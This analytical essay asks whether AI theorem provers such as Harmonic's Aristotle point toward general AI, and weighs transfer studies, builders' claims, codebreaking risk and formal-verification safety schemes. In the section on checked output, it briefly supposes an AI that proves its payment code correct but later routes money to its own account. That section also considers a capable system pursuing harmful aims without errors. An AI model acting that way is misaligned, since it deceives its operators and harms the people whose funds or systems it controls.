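The informal proof doesn't have to be correct. In Aristotle's draft for one 2025 Olympiad problem, a sequence of positive whole numbers "becomes strictly decreasing" and must therefore eventually become constant. That is a contradiction, because a strictly decreasing sequence never repeats a value. The draft mixed up several meanings of "decreasing". Aristotle fixed the error while translating the argument into Lean, and kept the main idea.

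Harmonic built Aristotle by training an existing large language model with reinforcement learning on Lean proofs. The version used at the Olympiad had over 200 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as AlphaProof's network. When Aristotle proves an intermediate goal, Harmonic also trains it on that proof as a proof of that goal in its own right, much like the robotics technique that Szegedy borrowed in 2020. On hard problems, Aristotle retrains on its own earlier attempts, whereas AlphaProof trains on variants of the problem. A separate solver, modeled on AlphaGeometry, handles geometry outside Lean.

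Aristotle produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. The other AI systems that reached gold that year, including general models that wrote their proofs in prose, also failed to solve the sixth. People translated the problem statements into formal language, as they had for AlphaProof, but Aristotle formalized all the lemmas itself.

Aristotle's work outside the contest is perhaps more informative. When the Harmonic Team ran it on chapters of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each. The book uses its own definitions of integers and sets instead of Mathlib's, so Aristotle had to work with unfamiliar material. These results are some evidence that it can generalize within mathematics.

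### From contest problems to programs and chips

In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to programs written in C and chip designs written in Verilog (KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*). Harmonic's product page for *Aristotle* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from web servers by asking for a reply longer than the message they had sent. A conventional program translates the C code into Lean. The user then states a property in English, such as "The response is never longer than the request", and Aristotle writes it as a theorem and looks for a proof. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input, but it establishes the property the user wanted only if the theorem states that property correctly.

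In *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Harmonic regards this move as confirming its early hypothesis that an AI with outstanding mathematical reasoning would also do well in other quantitative fields, particularly software engineering. The company reports that Aristotle scored 96.8% on VERINA, a test of code verification.

That result is weaker evidence of general ability than it first appears. Once the code is in Lean, "this program never returns too much data" is a theorem like any other, and a good prover should be able to prove it. Harmonic has found a valuable use for theorem proving, but it takes largely the same skill as proving other theorems.

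A case at DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, is better evidence. KSL reports that, according to the laboratory, Aristotle took four hours to recreate some of the reactor's control software from only one paper and 254 words of instructions. The task required reading and programming as well as proof. But Aristotle began as a general language model and may have been able to read papers and write programs before it proved any theorems.

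### Where the builders say this leads

Some of the builders' statements are about how an AGI could advance mathematics, while others are about how mathematics could contribute to AGI. The table sorts them by the four meanings of "path": a test, a training ground, a component and a sufficient route.

| Builder | Statement | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Luong, January 2024 | Olympiad geometry is a milestone "on the path towards more advanced and general AI systems" | Training ground |
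| Google DeepMind, July 2024 | AGI with advanced mathematical reasoning could open up new areas of science | None |
| Hubert and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematics is a good domain in which to measure and develop reasoning | Test and training ground |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI will combine a general model, search and planning, and specialized tools | Component |
| Harmonic, founding statement | Work on mathematical reasoning will lead to better AI "across different domains" | Training ground |
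| Harmonic, 2024 funding announcement | AI better than humans at mathematics will speed up science and engineering | None |
| The Harmonic Team, 2025 | Mathematical reasoning may "unlock a much broader set of reasoning abilities" | Training ground |

Critics who quote the opening of DeepMind's July 2024 announcement have chosen a poor example, because it describes what an AGI skilled in mathematics could do, and that AGI might not come from theorem proving. The January announcement of AlphaGeometry is more useful to them, because in it Trinh and Luong describe a long-term goal of developing "the sophisticated problem-solving and reasoning that general AI systems will depend on". The Decoder reports that Quoc Le, another of AlphaGeometry's creators, told the Financial Times it was a "crucial step towards building an AGI". So some of DeepMind's boldest language was about AlphaGeometry, its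 narrowest prover, whose score Duan and colleagues later matched with random guesses.

DeepMind's statements are also often about methods. Trinh and Luong suggest that training on large amounts of machine-made data could shape future AI systems, in mathematics and beyond. Hassabis writes that the silver medal showed that AlphaGo's techniques could produce advanced mathematical reasoning, "laying the foundation for our most capable general models". On this account, AlphaProof need not get better at anything except proofs, because engineers learn a technique from one project and use it in the next. This differs from transfer within a single model, and testing a prover on tasks outside mathematics would not detect it, but it matters just as much to someone worried about the pace of AI.

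Hassabis gives thin evidence for it. He says Gemini reached gold in 2025 with an approach inspired by AlphaGo, but he doesn't say what it took from AlphaProof. He also thinks mathematics wouldn't be enough, because a truly general AI must understand the physical world.

Harmonic's official goal, mathematical superintelligence, is narrower than its name suggests because it requires superiority only in mathematics. A system could reach that goal and still be very bad at negotiation or biology. Harmonic expects the main benefits in quantitative fields. The founders' comments to Sequoia about strong general reasoning show wider hopes, and the Harmonic Team call the potential for broader reasoning the most important reason for the work. Their paper's introduction gives transfer from mathematics to other reasoning as a motivation, but the experiments test Aristotle only on mathematics, so they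 don't show whether that transfer happens.

Axiom, a younger company, has a bolder aim. When Carina Hong launched it in 2025, she said it aimed to build a superintelligent reasoner that improves itself, with an AI mathematician as the first step. Szegedy's 2019 draft similarly put a superhuman mathematician first and aimed at open-ended self-improvement. If Axiom later has to train its mathematician on other subjects as well, mathematics would be a good place to start but not a sufficient route to superintelligence.

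## Do these claims and results show that better theorem proving makes AI more capable in general?

A critic could turn the builders' own words against them:

1. The builders of theorem provers say that their work leads to general intelligence.
2. They are well placed to know.
3. So better theorem proving probably makes AI more capable in general.
4. So anyone who funds provers for the sake of safety also brings forward the systems they are worried about.

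Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form. The LessWrong post *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* comes closest, but it is about the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics, an academic centre led by Jeremy Avigad, and does not mention DeepMind, Harmonic or Szegedy. Its author argues from the nature of mathematics and does not rely on builders' statements. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not develop a thought for long, and the author blames the vague, rambling text it learned from. Formal proofs are precise and cite exactly the results they need, so the author thinks a model that learned to predict conclusions from assumptions would acquire the mind of a mathematician.

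This was a reasonable guess at the time, but general models have since learned to reason at length in ordinary language before they answer, so formal proofs were not the only way to get extended reasoning from a machine.

The premise that AI builders present theorem proving as a path to general intelligence or superintelligence is only partly true. Hassabis expects specialized tools to be one component of a general system, and Harmonic's official goal is superiority in mathematics alone. Szegedy's 2020 forecast and Axiom's launch statement fit the premise better.

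Some funders of safety research accept something like this claim and count the added capability as a benefit. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the agency hopes to show that this approach "yields key superhuman capabilities" for managing physical systems, possibly starting with electricity grids, supply chains and mobile networks. A system could balance a grid better than any engineer without being generally intelligent. Still, a critic can fairly point out that ARIA expects the same grant to produce both capability and safety.

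### What the builders are in a position to know

Whether practice at proofs makes a model better at other tasks, such as diagnosing illness, is an experimental question, and Harmonic's published experiments test Aristotle only on mathematics. The builders see their systems' results before anyone else does, so their expectations deserve some weight. But the engineers who built Deep Blue knew more than anyone about chess computers and still had no special insight into whether work on chess would improve machine translation.

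Bold goals also help a company raise money and hire people. Sequoia Capital, which invests in Harmonic, repeats the goal of mathematical superintelligence in its short description of the company. Harmonic presented "recursive self-improvement" on a recruiting card as a way to reach mathematical superintelligence. The phrase may mean only that a prover trains on its own proofs, as Aristotle already does.

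The builders may still be sincere. Szegedy published his forecast while he worked at Google and had no start-up of his own to promote. But a founder who had good evidence of transfer and one who only hoped for it would tell investors and recruits much the same thing.

People who build general models make similar forecasts. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that much of science is engineering plus mathematics, and that within a year models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). On Brown's account, a model that had only learned to prove theorems would still lack the engineering.

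The builders' statements are much better evidence of what they intend than of whether theorem proving makes AI more capable in general. If Axiom says that an AI mathematician is its first step towards a superintelligent reasoner, it will presumably attempt the next step. A critic can object to funding such a company for that reason alone, whether or not learning to prove theorems makes a model better at anything else.

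### What a model gains from practising mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics improves a language model's other abilities. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model not yet trained to answer users, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and earning a reward when the final answer was right.

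They then compared average scores, in percent, on three groups of four tests:

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

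(The paper gives the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both copies improved at mathematics and at other reasoning. On the remaining tasks, the copy trained by imitation got much worse, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning got slightly better. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested more than 20 existing models. Most of the models that were good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects, but those trained by reinforcement learning consistently carried over more than those trained by imitation. This matters here because AlphaProof and Aristotle both learned largely by reinforcement.

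The averages make the transfer look larger than it probably was. On the planning test, the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after reinforcement learning, but the copies trained by imitation scored nearly 70%. The original model may have scored low only because it didn't give its answers in the expected form, which almost any training would fix. The other gains were smaller, from 42.6% to 57.7% on hard science questions, from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming, and from 37.6% to 40.2% on medical exam questions.

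Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on the mathematics tests)

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the original score, so a test on which the model started very low can dominate the index. The reported index for other reasoning is about 80, but it falls to about 15 without the planning test. For the tasks that need little reasoning, the index falls from 29 to about 5 without one test of questions about conversations, on which the model had started at 10%.

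Practising only mathematics improved the model's results in some other subjects, most of all in those where the work resembles mathematics. It gained fifteen points on hard science questions, a substantial improvement that a critic can fairly cite. Its three-point gain on medical questions is much less alarming.

Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choice less than imitation did. It shifted the rankings of logical words such as "but" and "so" the most, whereas imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task. Reinforcement learning may have mostly taught the model to make better use of reasoning it had already learned from ordinary text. If so, the transfer depends on broad earlier training, and a prover trained on little except Lean would have less of that reasoning to use.

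All of this training used informal mathematics, written in ordinary language. The model was rewarded only for its final answer, so a bad argument that happened to reach the right number still earned the reward. Lean would reject that argument, so training on formal proofs might teach more careful habits. Those habits might transfer better to other subjects, or they might transfer worse because a sequence of Lean commands looks so little like a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion. The experiment doesn't settle which, and it would need to be repeated with formal proofs before it could directly support the builders' claims.

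### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to an experiment in which AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. If skill at verifiable tasks carried over freely, the models that now prove famous theorems should also have become very good at work that no program can grade.

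This is evidence against strong transfer, and theorem proving is about as checkable as a task can be. But the evidence doesn't rule out weaker transfer, because a gap can widen while both sides improve. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly. They call these their first results and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Some safety researchers are counting on AI to improve faster at formal mathematics than at other tasks. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post on a safety forum, predicts this will happen because the "beautifully clean training signal" of formal mathematics suits reinforcement learning. Theorists working on AI safety could then use artificial mathematicians while AI was still fairly weak in other areas. But if practice at proofs quickly made models better at everything, as critics fear, mathematics would not stay ahead for long, and theorists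 would get little extra time.

### Did general models learn from provers, or the other way round?

Specialized work came first, so general models could have benefited from it. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of science, told Quanta Magazine that the company has tried to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. AlphaProof won its silver medal in 2024.

In July 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, without needing Lean. Within months, general models were doing well in Lean too. In *Import AI 442*, Jack Clark (2026), another co-founder of Anthropic, describes a move from highly specialized mathematics models to general ones with the right tools. His example is Numina-Lean-Agent, which connects standard general models to software for working in Lean. It solved every problem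 in the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for university students, matching systems with far more machinery built specially for mathematics. Mathematicians also used it to formalize a research-level result, the Brascamp-Lieb theorem. Clark's company sells general models, but the Putnam result doesn't depend on his opinion of them.

The results of 2026 were much bigger. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on it, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Both groups relied heavily on Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s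 Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that OpenAI credited an advanced AI model with helping to solve the problem, and that a dispute over credit followed. The dispute makes it hard to judge from the result what the model can do alone.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a cleaner test of formalization, because people already had a proof. Since 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a community effort to formalize that proof in Lean. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress. Working largely by itself, Claude finished the formalization in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

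The Riemann hypothesis had no existing proof to translate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. He says he steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The work was a collaboration between an expert and a general model. Alpöge estimates that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, so it's hard to see how he could have completed it without a machine.

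An earlier result shows more of what Claude can do by itself. Anthropic employees asked it to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis and encouraged it after a first run failed. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related bound after a day and a half of coordinating about 60 copies of itself, Axios reports. It then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians did so, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version that confirmed the result Claude had already found.

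In all these cases, general ability seems to have helped mathematics more than the reverse. A company that wanted the best theorem prover at the end of 2026 would probably start with a general model, as Harmonic did when it built Aristotle a year earlier. This fits poorly with the strongest version of the builders' claim, that a prover becomes generally intelligent as it improves, because the systems that proved the most were general to begin with.

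Training on theorem proving could still make AI more capable in general. Companies train general models on a lot of mathematics, partly because the answers are easy to check, and the experiment by Huan and colleagues suggests that this training helps with science and programming. Outsiders don't know how much formal proof went into training Claude or OpenAI's models, or what difference it made. Hassabis's remark about AlphaGo's techniques is the closest thing to a laboratory's own account, but it includes no measurement of what formal proofs added.

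People also carry ideas between projects, as Szegedy could have when he moved from theorem provers to xAI and back. A grant that draws a talented mathematician into AI could help a general model in the same way.

How much a new prover project adds to general capability depends on when it starts. In 2019 few people were working on the problem, and a good idea about learning from checked proofs might have advanced the whole field. By late 2026, the largest AI companies had general models doing research mathematics, so one more specialized prover would probably make little difference. This weakens the fourth step of the critics' argument even if the third is true.

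### Codebreaking does not require general intelligence

Mathematical skill could also be dangerous even if it didn't improve an AI's other abilities. Banks and websites protect data with codes that are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems stay hard. RSA, a common one, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 takes less time than starting from 3,233 and finding 53 and 61. Websites commonly use numbers of about 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. Newer codes, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different problems that mathematicians also believe to be hard.

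A model that discovered a much faster way to factor large numbers could expose a lot of private data, even if it were hopeless at persuasion, planning and the other abilities people usually fear in advanced AI. Such a model could also learn by trial and reward, since a correct factorization is easy to check. So the critics could have good reason to worry about mathematical AI even if its skills don't transfer to other areas as they claim.

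This worry applies less to specialized provers than to general models that do research. A prover starts from a statement somebody has chosen, whereas a codebreaker has to think of the attack. Harmonic's recruiting card lists cryptography among the fields where people use Aristotle, and that work could well be defensive. A proof can rule out programming errors in encryption software, such as the one behind Heartbleed, but it doesn't help if the math problem that the encryption relies on turns out to be easy. For example, even a perfect implementation of RSA would offer no protection against someone who could factor large numbers quickly.

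### Does checked output make AI safer?

The builders reply that checkable reasoning is part of the solution. Harmonic argues in its founding statement that AI systems must have powerful and verifiable reasoning if they are to be "truthful, explainable, and aligned with us". If so, verifiable reasoning is necessary for a safe system, but it may be far from sufficient.

An AI system could write a payment program and correctly prove that the program always sends the requested amount to the requested account. The proof would be valuable, but it would cover only what the program does with a request, not whether the AI system will later request a transfer to its own account. To rule that out, someone would have to state "this system doesn't want to steal" as a theorem about a neural network, and nobody knows how to do that.

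Rajarshi, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, posted on a forum seeking funding for people to write formal proofs as training data, and presented this as AI safety work. A commenter raised a similar objection. They thought the proposal dealt with the risks of AI "being dumb rather than AI being smart", and that the risks of smart AI mattered more for human survival. This is a little too dismissive, because mistakes in medical or aviation software can kill people. But checking proofs catches errors, and a capable system with harmful aims could pursue those aims without making errors.

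Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2023 paper *Provably safe systems*, wants to harden the world's infrastructure with formally verified techniques so that even a malicious AI could not cause harm. Under the paper's scheme, a DNA synthesis machine would not run and a drone would not fly without a proof of safety. This protection would not depend on the AI's aims, because the AI could not fake the proof.

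This is a much better argument for provers, but it needs a precise statement of safety for every machine it covers. The scheme also requires AI that designs biochemicals to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Proving this would require an accurate model of the human body, and if the model were wrong, a poison could be proved safe. Software is easier, because a program's behavior follows from its code. The post *Provably Safe AI* predicts that AI will rapidly replace today's insecure software with provably correct versions, and says that doing the same for hardware is a much larger project.

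In September 2024, Omohundro named Harmonic, DeepSeek and xAI as companies making rapid progress on the skills his plan needs. But he thought that o1, a general model OpenAI released that week, might finally make the plan possible. If he was right, a safety funder who wants verified software may not need to pay for a specialized prover, and could spend the money on working out what should be proved.
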